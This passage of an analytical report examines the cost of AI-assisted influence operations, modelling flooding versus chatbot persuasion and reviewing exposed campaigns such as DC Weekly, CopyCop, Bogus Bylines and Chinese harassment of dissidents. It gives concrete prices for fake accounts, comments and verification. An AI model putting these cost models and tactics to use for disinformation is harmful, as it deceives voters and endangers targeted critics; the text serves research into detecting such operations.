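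An operator could try to avoid recruitment costs by sending unsolicited messages from fake accounts. Suppose each account costs ten cents and sends 60 messages before the platform removes it. If one message in 1,100 leads to a conversation, the rate at which the emailed voters enrolled, starting a conversation costs about $2, slightly less than recruiting someone on Meta.

If five conversations in a hundred produce a lasting change, each changed opinion costs about $40 and takes 22,000 messages. Changing 10,000 opinions would cost about $400,000, but it would also take 220 million messages and 3.7 million accounts. A stranger's message would probably do worse than a paid invitation from a university, so all these figures could be much higher. Money might be easier for the operator to get than accounts, and platforms would have many chances to detect the operation.

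Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading people recruited through Prolific could change at most 5,500 American opinions, because the site has only about 110,000 active users in the country. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of American adults would change about 57,000 opinions. That would cost roughly $4 million at the price of their small test, a third of what Project Lakhta spent in 2016.

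### Decay and opposing arguments

The effect of a conversation fades, but part of it can last for months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Five to ten months after the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

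Each conversation costs $2.64, so when the effect falls from 12.9 points to 1.9, the cost of 100 points of movement rises from $20 to $139. The later effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which would put the later cost between $80 and $660.

Decay matters less to an operator who needs a result on a particular day. Conversations held just before a vote would keep most of their effect, but the operator would have to reach everyone within a few days, when advertising tends to cost more. Even 1.9 points could decide a close contest if enough voters had these conversations. That some of the effect lasted so long suggests participants were not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Velez and colleagues cancelled their planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of their 21 points would have lasted.

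Opposing arguments could reduce the effect further. The experiments measured one persuader at a time, while voters in a real campaign hear from several. If both sides have equally good chatbots, their efforts may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might then pass to the companies that build the models, since they control which positions their models can be used to argue for.

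However, rival campaigns and fact-checkers can see public advertisements but not private conversations, so false claims made in private may go uncorrected for longer. Participants in the 2026 study were poor at spotting false claims themselves. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Chatbots may also be better at weakening opinions than at strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to do one or the other in conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy. It reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could increase their confidence. Such a tool would be more useful for creating doubt among opponents than for rallying supporters.

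## Comparing volume and targeting as writing costs fall

Chen and colleagues compared persuasive chatbots only with video advertising, and noted that flooding social media might be more cost-effective. Flooding is awkward to compare with chatbot conversations because it aims to control a discussion for a while, whereas a conversation offers a chance of changing one person's mind. But both cost money, and cheaper writing affects their costs differently.

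### The two prices

Five quantities determine what an operator pays:

- *g*, the generation cost of one post or message
- *d*, the distribution cost of one post
- *a*, the cost of getting one person's attention
- *k*, the number of messages the operator sends in a conversation
- *e*, the share of people who change their opinion as a lasting result

If *F* is the number of false posts needed to reach the chosen share of voice, then:

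cost of a flood = *F*(*g* + *d*)

cost of one changed opinion = (*a* + *kg*) / *e*

As *g* approaches zero, these become *Fd* and *a*/*e*. The choice then depends on the prices of accounts and attention, which cheap text does not directly lower.

The next table uses illustrative numbers. A discussion has 10,000 genuine posts in a day, and the operator wants false posts to make up 90% of the total, which takes 90,000 of them. Distribution costs a round figure of ten cents a post. A conversation takes 20 messages from the operator. Attention costs $2.59 per conversation, the amount Chen and colleagues spent on advertising and rewards in their paid campaign. The table also assumes that 5% of people change their opinion, the effect they measured after five weeks.

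| | Human writer | Reviewed draft | Unread draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one item | $0.44 | $0.13 | $0.01 |
| Writing 90,000 posts | $39,600 | $11,700 | $900 |
| Distributing 90,000 posts | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| **Whole flood** | **$48,600** | **$20,700** | **$9,900** |
| Writing 20 messages | $8.80 | $2.60 | $0.20 |
| One person's attention | $2.59 | $2.59 | $2.59 |
| **One changed opinion** | **$228** | **$104** | **$56** |

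Writing's share of the cost falls from 81% to 9% for the flood and from 77% to 7% for the conversation, so further price cuts would save little. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price of 0.015 cents an item, the flood would cost $9,014 and a changed opinion would cost $52.

The $8.80 estimate is probably too high because it assumes nearly five minutes of work per message. The debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took about 95 seconds. At that speed, 20 messages cost $2.89 in wages at Musser's average rate, and a changed opinion costs $110. Using a language model would then halve that cost rather than cut it by three-quarters.

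### Which strategy gains more

In the table, switching from human writers to unread drafts makes the flood 80% cheaper and changing an opinion 76% cheaper. The flood costs as much as changing 213 opinions with human writers and 177 with unread drafts, so nearly free text barely alters the choice between the two strategies.

That result depends on the numbers. When *g* falls, the strategy that spent more of its budget on writing gains more. Writing makes up *g*/(*g* + *d*) of a flood's cost and *kg*/(*a* + *kg*) of a conversation's. The first fraction is larger whenever:

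*a* > *kd*

Cheap text therefore favours flooding over targeting if one person's attention costs more than distributing as many posts as a conversation has messages. In the example, attention costs $2.59 and distributing 20 posts costs $2.00, so flooding gains slightly more than targeting.

In practice, distribution often costs less than ten cents a post. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 fake comments, or five euro cents each. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments, or about 0.8 US cents each. At 0.8 cents a comment, the cost of the flood falls from $40,320 with human writers to $1,620 with unread AI drafts. The flood used to cost as much as changing 177 opinions and now costs as much as changing 29, so cheap text clearly favours flooding.

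The comparison reverses when distribution costs more than 13 cents a post. A phone verification in Japan costs $4.93 on average, or about eight cents a post if the account lasts for 60 posts. The cost rises above 13 cents a post if the platform removes the account before its 38th post.

The formulas predict that unreviewed noise should gain first, and that work that used to consist almost entirely of skilled labour should gain most in the end. They also predict that volume and tailoring should stop competing for writers but still compete for accounts and attention.

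### Unreviewed noise gains first

A bad post does little harm to a flood of posts, so operators who rely on volume can stop reviewing drafts, while those who rely on credibility still need to review theirs. At that stage, the cost of the flood in the table has already fallen by 80%, but the cost of changing an opinion has fallen by only 54%.

Copypasta weakens this prediction. If the operator copies each 44-cent post 200 times, the text for the flood costs $198. Using a model to write every post at one cent each would cost more, and even at Luna's price it would cut the total bill by only 2%. The operator would save much more if varied wording helped accounts last longer. Doubling the number of posts per account would halve the cost of distribution, saving $4,500. The prediction therefore applies mainly to floods that need varied text, and the benefit should include longer-lasting accounts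 as well as cheaper text.

Slow adoption would be weak evidence against this prediction. Musser recalls that analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, but deepfakes remained a minor tactic long after the technology existed. AI-generated images became more common in disinformation only with the rise of text-to-image generators, and not necessarily in Russian disinformation. It would be stronger evidence against the prediction if operators had access to a model but still paid people to check posts meant only to distract. The prediction would also be wrong if persuasion operations used models to cut costs before flooding operations did, or if platforms removed accounts with varied posts as quickly as accounts with copied ones.

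### Skilled work gains most in the end

Holding conversations, translating and maintaining a persona used to take hours of a capable person's time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation, and their AI moved opinions nearly twice as far as the canvassers did. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in model charges per conversation. Hackenburg's AI wrote much more than Chen's, but even at ten times the price, a conversation would cost a small fraction of £33. Few troll farms would pay £140 an hour, but the comparison shows how much skilled labour a model can replace.

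Better models also increase *e*. A more persuasive conversation changes more minds for the same attention, while filler takes up the same space however well it is written. If a troll farm's employee changes 2.5% of opinions, half the model's rate, the cost of changing one opinion falls from $456 with the employee to $56 with the model, or by 88%. That is more than the 80% fall for the flood, but less than the 96% fall when fake comments cost 0.8 cents each.

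The prediction is most likely to hold for operators who already have people's attention. If attention costs ten cents, the price of a changed opinion falls 98%, from $356 to $6. Political campaigns that openly text their own lists of voters may be close to this. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes platforms that train bots to sound like candidates and hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants from their representatives, which may make later conversations more useful.

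A company that owns a popular chatbot also has its users' attention, but not necessarily for politics, and it would usually have to wait for an opening to raise the subject. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot found an opening to mention basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% of these conversations concerned elections or voting.

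A model lets some operators do things they could not do before. Musser suggests that countries whose propagandists often make language mistakes may have had to rely on volume because they could not create believable personas. A fluent model may raise such an operator's *e* from almost zero, which matters more than any saving on wages.

The prediction would fail if field trials found that strangers rarely answer a persuasive chatbot, or that those who do soon return to their old views. Then *a*/*e* could be thousands of dollars even if the text were free. The prediction would also be in doubt if operators with poor language skills adopted good models and their personas still attracted no more replies or followers than before.

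### Accounts replace writers as the shared limit

In the hypothetical troll farm from the first section, one tailored reply took as long to write as ten generic comments. When a model writes both, each uses just one post from one account.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts that each post 20 times a day. Those 20,000 posts could make up 90% of a discussion that also has about 2,200 genuine posts. If the operator instead sent 20,000 private messages to strangers, and one in 1,000 replied (an illustrative rate), 20 conversations would start. If 5% of those conversations succeeded, one person would change their opinion. The operator can now produce enough text for both approaches, but still has to choose between them because the number of accounts is limited.

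Volume and persuasion also compete for attention. If a flood of filler makes up 90% of a discussion, it takes about 90% of the views that the operator's persuasive posts would otherwise get. Posting filler also makes an account look suspicious, and if the platform removes the account, the operator loses its followers. An operator who wants both volume and persuasion therefore has reason to use separate accounts for each, in separate discussions.

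Leaked plans could contradict this prediction by showing that managers still choose between generic and tailored text based on staff hours. Accounts that posted in high volume and also persuaded people, without losing followers or being removed sooner, could contradict it too. If AI agents could open and maintain as many accounts as an operator wanted, attention would be the only remaining limit.

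### Where the answer flips

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the flood and the conversation with unread drafts. The last column shows how many opinions the operator could change through conversation for the price of the flood. The higher this number, the cheaper persuasion looks relative to flooding.

| Assumption | Flood | One changed opinion | Opinions for the price of the flood |
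|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $9,900 | $56 | 177 |
| Local discussion with 200 genuine posts | $198 | $56 | 4 |
| Censors delete 90% of genuine posts | $990 | $56 | 18 |
| Distribution costs 0.8 cents a post | $1,620 | $56 | 29 |
| Only 0.5% of people change their opinion | $9,900 | $558 | 18 |
| Attention costs ten cents | $9,900 | $6 | 1,650 |
| Flood lasts five weeks | $346,500 | $56 | 6,210 |
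| Ranking shows false posts 1% as often | $990,000 | $56 | 17,742 |

**The operator's aim** matters most. At a 90% share of voice, about 35% of people who read ten random posts see nothing genuine. If 100,000 people read the discussion that day, the flood hides the genuine posts from about 35,000 of them, at 28 cents each. For an operator who only wants to keep a damaging story out of sight for a day, that is far cheaper than changing opinions at $56 each. For an operator who wants votes, flooding matches that $56 price only if it changes at least 177 votes, or about one per 200 people who missed the genuine posts. Nobody has measured whether missing a story for a day has an effect that large.

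Flooding gets more expensive the longer it lasts, because the operator must keep paying as new genuine posts appear. Chen and colleagues' 5% effect was still present after five weeks. A five-week flood would cost as much as changing 6,210 opinions.

**Audience size** affects the two strategies differently. The cost of flooding a discussion depends on how many people post in it, while the cost of persuasion depends on how many people's opinions the operator wants to change. Flooding is cheapest where many people read and few post. Persuasion is also limited in small places by the number of people available. If all 20,000 adults in a town saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement and responded at the same rate as its original audience, one in 113, there would be 177 conversations and about nine changed opinions. A larger budget would not help without a better way of reaching people. Flooding is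 limited in national discussions, where it may need hundreds of thousands of new accounts a day.

Home and foreign operators face different costs. A government that controls its own platforms can delete genuine posts as well as bury them, and each deletion means it needs nine fewer false posts. A foreign operator usually has to leave the genuine posts up, and it may also need local phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp. In the Cambridge index, an average verification in Russia cost eight cents, or 0.13 cents a post if each account posts 60 times. The equivalent in Japan was about eight cents a post. A home operator may have an even larger advantage in persuasion if it has a party's contact list or a name that voters trust.

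A poor operator can afford to flood a small discussion but not to persuade many people. With $500, it could write 90% of the posts in a discussion that has about 500 genuine ones, or change nine people's opinions. With $5 million, a rich operator could in principle change almost 90,000 opinions, but Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their advertisement to half of American adults would change only about 57,000. The operator would have to spend the rest of the money on other ways of getting attention, such as influencers or news outlets.

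*Polarization by Design* (2025) models what rich and powerful groups do when persuasion gets cheaper. In the model, an elite can pay to shape public opinion to win later policy contests. Whenever it does, society becomes more polarised or stays as it is, and cheaper persuasion speeds up polarisation. The model assumes that AI lowers the whole cost of changing opinions, but in the example here, even free text lowers the price only to $52, so faster polarisation would require cheaper attention or a larger lasting effect.

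Rival operators tend to cancel out each other's persuasion, but the posts they use to flood a discussion can add up. If two hostile operators each add 45,000 posts to the example discussion, neither has a majority, but together their posts make up 90% of it, and each operator has paid half the cost of burying the genuine posts. Rivalry therefore favours flooding when the aim is to ruin a discussion, but makes it much less effective when the aim is to make one opinion look dominant. Competition also raises the price of attention. Chen and colleagues note that advertising costs tend to rise as a major election approaches, and doubling *a* would raise the cost of changing one opinion from $56 to $108.

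How quickly platforms respond can change whether volume or targeting works better. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that sellers delivered about 76.5% of fake engagement within 72 hours in 2025, down from 96% in 2024. Four weeks after purchase, 43% was still online on X, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky. Slow removals mainly hurt persuasion, because a flood of posts meant to last an afternoon can succeed even if the platform removes them all a week later. Stopping such a short flood requires fast removals or ranking.

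Delivery of fake comments on advertisements varied widely by platform. On Instagram, where comments were very cheap, the sellers delivered more than three times as many as the researchers had ordered. About a quarter of the order arrived on X, less than 1% on Facebook, and none on TikTok at the prices the researchers paid. The average price of 0.8 cents a comment is therefore a poor guide to the price on any one platform.

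## What operators have done with cheap text

Operators could use what they save on writing to post more, cover more topics and languages, write better posts or employ fewer people. The operations exposed so far have mostly posted more and covered more topics and languages. There is less evidence that their writing has improved, and no clear evidence that they have cut staff. One of the most successful operations, a Russian front in Latin America, got most of its published research from people it had hired.

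### DC Weekly before and after AI

The best before-and-after evidence comes from DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Its journalists did not exist, and most of its articles were ordinary news that made it look like a real publication. The operators planted more than a dozen false stories among them, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

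At first the site copied articles word for word, mainly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. On about 20 September 2023 it began using a language model, identified in one article as OpenAI's GPT-3, to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators did not read all the results. Some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, such as to favour Republicans or take a cynical tone about NATO. Other notes showed that the model was scoring source articles by importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite. These mistakes fit the prediction that filler would be the first content operators stopped reviewing.

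Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the switch, using the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the slump as their baseline, which makes the increase smaller. They also found a statistically significant jump in weekly output at the switch. The slump weakens this evidence, because a return to normal at the same moment would also look like a jump.

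The reason for the slump is unknown. Staff may have been busy setting up the new system, or the operation may have run short of money or people and then recovered. Wack and colleagues accept that other internal changes could have contributed to the later increase. They also had no comparison with a similar site that kept copying articles.

Rewriting articles with a model, instead of copying them, more likely solved a shortage of suitable articles than saved money. A site that only copied needed stories that already had the right slant, which limited it to a few partisan sources. With a model, it could translate a Russian story or add the slant to a mainstream American one. Copying an article costs almost nothing, while reading and rewriting a 1,000-token article would have cost about 12 cents at the $0.00006 a token that Musser recorded for OpenAI's largest model.

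The articles also covered more subjects. The researchers used a statistical model with 28 topics to measure each article's entropy, which is zero if the article is entirely about one topic and higher if it mixes several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, roughly equivalent to going from 1.3 to 1.6 equally weighted topics per article. This measures the site's variety only indirectly, because it describes the mixture within each article. A site that published one article on each of the 28 topics could still score zero.

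The change of sources is more direct evidence, as are the results of a classifier that scored articles from June and October 2023 by subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, while it fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October probably explains part of the shift, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for discussion of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended the new mix of subjects.

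The rewritten articles were no more persuasive than the copied ones. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, articles from both periods increased agreement with the author's main claim. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods. The copied articles came from writers at established outlets, so the model's rewrites matched a fairly high standard. The experiment used only ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine.

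DC Weekly's extra articles made the site a more believable place to publish the planted stories. They weren't a flood or an attempt to persuade, and nobody has shown that a busier site helped the planted stories spread. Cheap filler may matter more when an operation has to start again. Within months of the exposure, similar sites appeared that claimed to cover other American cities and also used AI. A new site needs many articles to look established, and rewriting a thousand would now cost about $1.40 at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices.

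### More sites, languages and clients

Graphika's November 2025 review describes similar growth elsewhere. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that works much like DC Weekly, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. It uses language models to plagiarise, translate and edit articles, and has added fake fact-checking organisations that publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish articles from the state broadcaster CGTN in English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and other languages.

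Translation used to require people who knew both languages, so these networks probably saved skilled labour as well as typing. They put little of the saved labour into checking what they published. CopyCop left prompts in some of its articles and headlines, and some of the images on the Falsos Amigos sites still had CGTN's logo on them. Graphika concludes that researchers' expectations of more sophisticated operations were largely overstated.

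Some of the growth may come from firms that work for several clients. After OpenAI exposed a Chinese operation called Sneer Review in June 2025, Graphika found X accounts using the same method to post both for and against China. Other accounts supported Russia, the Iranian opposition or India's ruling party. Graphika thinks the most likely explanation is a commercial operator serving several clients. The 2023 forecast was that such firms would gain from automation.

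Two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write comments in bulk. The first, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, probably came from a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its accounts posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators of the second, Tech and Tariffs, requested large batches of short, colloquial comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with criticism. Neither campaign appeared to attract much real engagement.

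The Data Center Bandwagon team also worked on its accounts. It asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. An internal report on Facebook covered building believable personas, keeping backup accounts and buying advertisements. This supports the prediction that accounts would replace writers as the main limit, at least for this team.

Both groups used a monitored American model although they could have downloaded capable Chinese ones. OpenAI could not explain the choice. Musser suggests that many operators settle for whatever is easiest to use, which would explain it.

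### Staff and reach in China's "cyber special operations"

The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi also described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, one of the user's documents claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in a single province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams reportedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents, mostly with open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI's investigators could not verify these claims.

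If the numbers are right, a well-equipped operation still employs many people. Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, had similarly said that the operations the company had disrupted were still using human writers alongside AI (Michigan Public, 2024). But none of this shows how many people the operators would have needed without AI.

The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The unit averaged about 250 posts per platform, which is far too few to flood a large discussion but perhaps enough to flood a small one.

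Writing probably did not limit this unit. If the unit included the whole team of 300, its 50,000 posts averaged 167 per person, less than one shift's quota at the Russian troll farm Cyber Front Z. But the unit may have been much smaller, and the user did not say what period the posts covered. The teams also posted mostly inside China, where the user counted millions of posts.

The 0.3% figure is good evidence that few posts were widely popular, but most genuine posts never reach 300 shares or comments either, and a post with 50 replies might matter in a small community of exiles. Some of the shares may also have come from the operation's own accounts. Still, the low figure is more believable because the user had every reason to report success to superiors.

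### Harm to individual critics

Some of the tactics did not need an audience. The user's documents mention more than 100 tactics, including flooding conversations critical of the Communist Party with favourable or irrelevant posts, sending false complaints to platforms, publishing dissidents' personal information and targeting their mental health. According to the documents, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up.

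The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, into arguing and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also claimed to have created dozens of accounts with Hui's name and picture so that people searching for him would find those instead. In late November 2025, OpenAI's investigators confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name returned a page of imitation accounts. They could not establish whether the complaints had caused the restriction.

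A false complaint has to mislead only the moderator or automated system that handles it, so views and shares don't measure its success. Burying a person's name in search results is much easier than burying a national discussion. On Bluesky, the investigators found five accounts impersonating Hui, all created on the same day in December 2024. The user said the aim was to take dissidents' names before they joined. Even five false accounts can fill the results when no genuine one exists.

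In another case, the user described a campaign to spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such posts in 2023. Cheap text and images would make such harassment easier to repeat against many people. However, some of the most threatening tactics required police power or people on the scene. The user described officers arresting a woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Other operators reportedly posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

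Despite the harassment, the accounts of Hui and another target, the dissident Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", were still active at the end of November 2025. But the operation could seriously harm some of its targets even though it had little influence on public opinion.

### Attempts at tailored messages

Graphika reports that the Chinese company GoLaxy claims, in leaked documents, to use AI to collect data, profile users and write messages tailored to them in large operations. Graphika's researchers had not seen compelling evidence of such a campaign. Pamir Consulting, an American firm, alleges that GoLaxy has links to the Chinese military.

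A company's papers may describe what it hopes to build or sell. But outsiders are less likely to notice tailored messages than a flood of messages, particularly if the tailored ones are private, so the lack of observed cases is only moderate evidence that GoLaxy's system was not in use.

OpenAI's February report describes a small case of tailoring. Users probably based in China wrote to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, offering paid consulting work on behalf of a Hong Kong company. One user uploaded screenshots of a recipient's LinkedIn profile to personalise an email. The users may have been trying to recruit sources. The investigators found no evidence that anyone replied.

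A romance scam in the same report came closer to automated persuasion at scale. The scammers, who probably worked in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with interests such as golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT and automated tools continued the conversation. The scammers' own records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

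Scammers can pay for advertisements with the money they take from victims, but an influence operator who recruits people the same way gets no money back. This may help explain why automated conversations have become a practical tool for fraud but rarely appear in public reports on influence operations.

### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

The two operations in OpenAI's October 2026 report reached more people by getting material into the news. The Iranian one, named Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and pitched their articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that investigators found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, an average of six or seven a month. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers.

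The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, on how authentic the writing seemed. This case is some of the best evidence that AI helps operators with skilled work, because the articles had to satisfy an editor, but it does not show how many articles the same people could have placed without a model.

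The operation also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. The comments and articles were equally cheap to generate, but only the articles reached larger outlets, which already had audiences. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that the articles often drew little response too.

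The Russian operation, Dark Clark, ran an organization called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-generated persona. Local employees did much of the research, apparently without knowing who was behind the center. The operators discussed wage scales, hiring and firing in reports they wrote with ChatGPT.

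They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. Fact-checkers and officials also responded to other fakes from the operation.

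OpenAI placed the Iranian operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale and the Russian one in Category Five. Johnson describes these as the first high-impact campaigns the company has reported. The denials show that the stories had become hard for officials to ignore, but not how many people believed them. A denial can also spread a rumour to people who had not heard it.

The company's investigators compared the campaigns the operators had mentioned. Those that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This matches the earlier results for No Bell, which placed articles in African news outlets. In each case, AI made parts of a traditional method easier, but someone still had to win over editors or manage employees.

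### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections in November 2026 were the first since models became this cheap and capable. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported in October that Russia, China and Iran had all been active, with Russia the most aggressive. Officials worried that foreign operators would use AI to plan campaigns and choose audiences, but it was unclear whether the operators were doing so for the midterms.

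DiResta cites firmer evidence of such planning from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which found that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. The report also found that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova had used Claude to produce articles. The Iranian case suggests that AI can save managers' time as well as writers', but the cost per post doesn't include the time managers save.

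On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An operator pays nothing when a chatbot repeats a claim, and the person who asked may trust the answer more than a stranger's post. The number of voters who received such answers is unknown, so the effect on the election is also unknown.

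Technology companies judged AI's effect on the 2024 elections to be small. Graphika quotes Meta's conclusion that it was "modest and limited in scope". Those elections are a poor guide to 2026, because both models and operators have changed since. Weaker monitoring may also have hidden more of the activity in 2026, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that little happened. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes declining cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

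### Volume compared with reach

The table covers the main cases and one other from Graphika's review, Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels.

| Operation | Use of AI | Growth or output | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly, Russia | Choosing and rewriting articles | Daily output up 2.4 times | Tens of thousands repeated one planted story |
| CopyCop, Russia | Copying, translating and editing articles | Over 200 new websites in 2025 | Little engagement with most posts |
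| Shadow Play, China | Voiceovers and images | Over 4,500 videos | 120 million recorded views, few real comments |
| Cyber special operations, China | Monitoring, profiling, translation, writing | Over 50,000 posts by one unit | Under 0.3% had more than 300 shares or comments |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, China | Bulk comments, images, some code | Comments in at least four languages | Category One |
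| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Improving articles, pitches, comments | Nearly 100 articles | Category Four |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Fake documents, scripts, internal reports | Not known | Category Five |

High output did not reliably bring a large audience. The third column mostly records output, because only DC Weekly and Operation Overload have a documented period before they used AI. Overload's growth was mainly in images and videos.

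An operation's average engagement can be low even when one false story spreads widely, because thousands of others go unread. CopyCop's posts got little engagement, but Graphika notes that the French agency VIGINUM considered the operation highly visible. If cheap text lets an operator try more stories, more of them might spread widely without raising the average. The DC Weekly study does not test this, because it counted all the site's articles together and most of them were filler.

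Shadow Play shows how hard it can be to interpret view counts. Its 120 million views come to about 27,000 a video, which would be a substantial audience if the views were real. Graphika's researchers doubted that the videos had engaged people, since some had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. The views might be fake too. Buying 120 million views would cost about €7,700 at the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid on X, although YouTube's prices may differ. But real people can watch without commenting, so the missing comments do not prove that the views were fake.

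### What takedown reports miss

Takedown reports cover operations that somebody caught, and careless operations are easier to catch. DC Weekly's leaked notes helped researchers date its switch to AI. A site whose staff read every article would have left fewer clues. Some operators do edit their drafts. In at least two cases, OpenAI found that someone had removed the long dashes ChatGPT often uses from articles before publishing them, in one case leaving the text garbled. The public record therefore probably overrepresents careless operations, which matters most for the claim that quality has stayed low.

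AI companies also see only their own services, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A later OpenAI report with the same title says its investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated requests. An operator who writes with a local model and uses ChatGPT only for an occasional translation would leave them little to find. Social media platforms can see how accounts behave but usually not which model wrote their posts. Graphika and other outside researchers mostly have to rely on public information.

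Low engagement may also reflect removals. In the Takaichi campaign, investigators found only posts that had survived early removals. The removed posts may have been more popular or even less popular. If removals kept the audience small, the same campaign could do better on a platform that removes posts more slowly. Its low view counts are therefore not a reliable forecast of how it would do without moderation.

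The organisations that publish these findings have their own interests. AI companies benefit if people believe misuse of their models has little effect. OpenAI also needs data centres, and its June report described foreign criticism of them as well as false claims about its own product. That does not make the evidence wrong, and the company did say the campaigns appeared to have little effect. Graphika sells services that track influence operations, so it might be expected to stress the danger, which makes its conclusion that most of them reach few people more credible.

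These biases affect comparisons within a single operation less than comparisons between operations. In Bogus Bylines, the same group used the same model to write articles and comments. The articles appeared in outlets with large followings, while the comments went almost unnoticed. Undetected operations might do better with both, but the bias towards careless operators does not easily explain why this one did so much better with articles. Fish Food also allows a comparison within one operation, because tweets from one prompt had very different audiences on different accounts.
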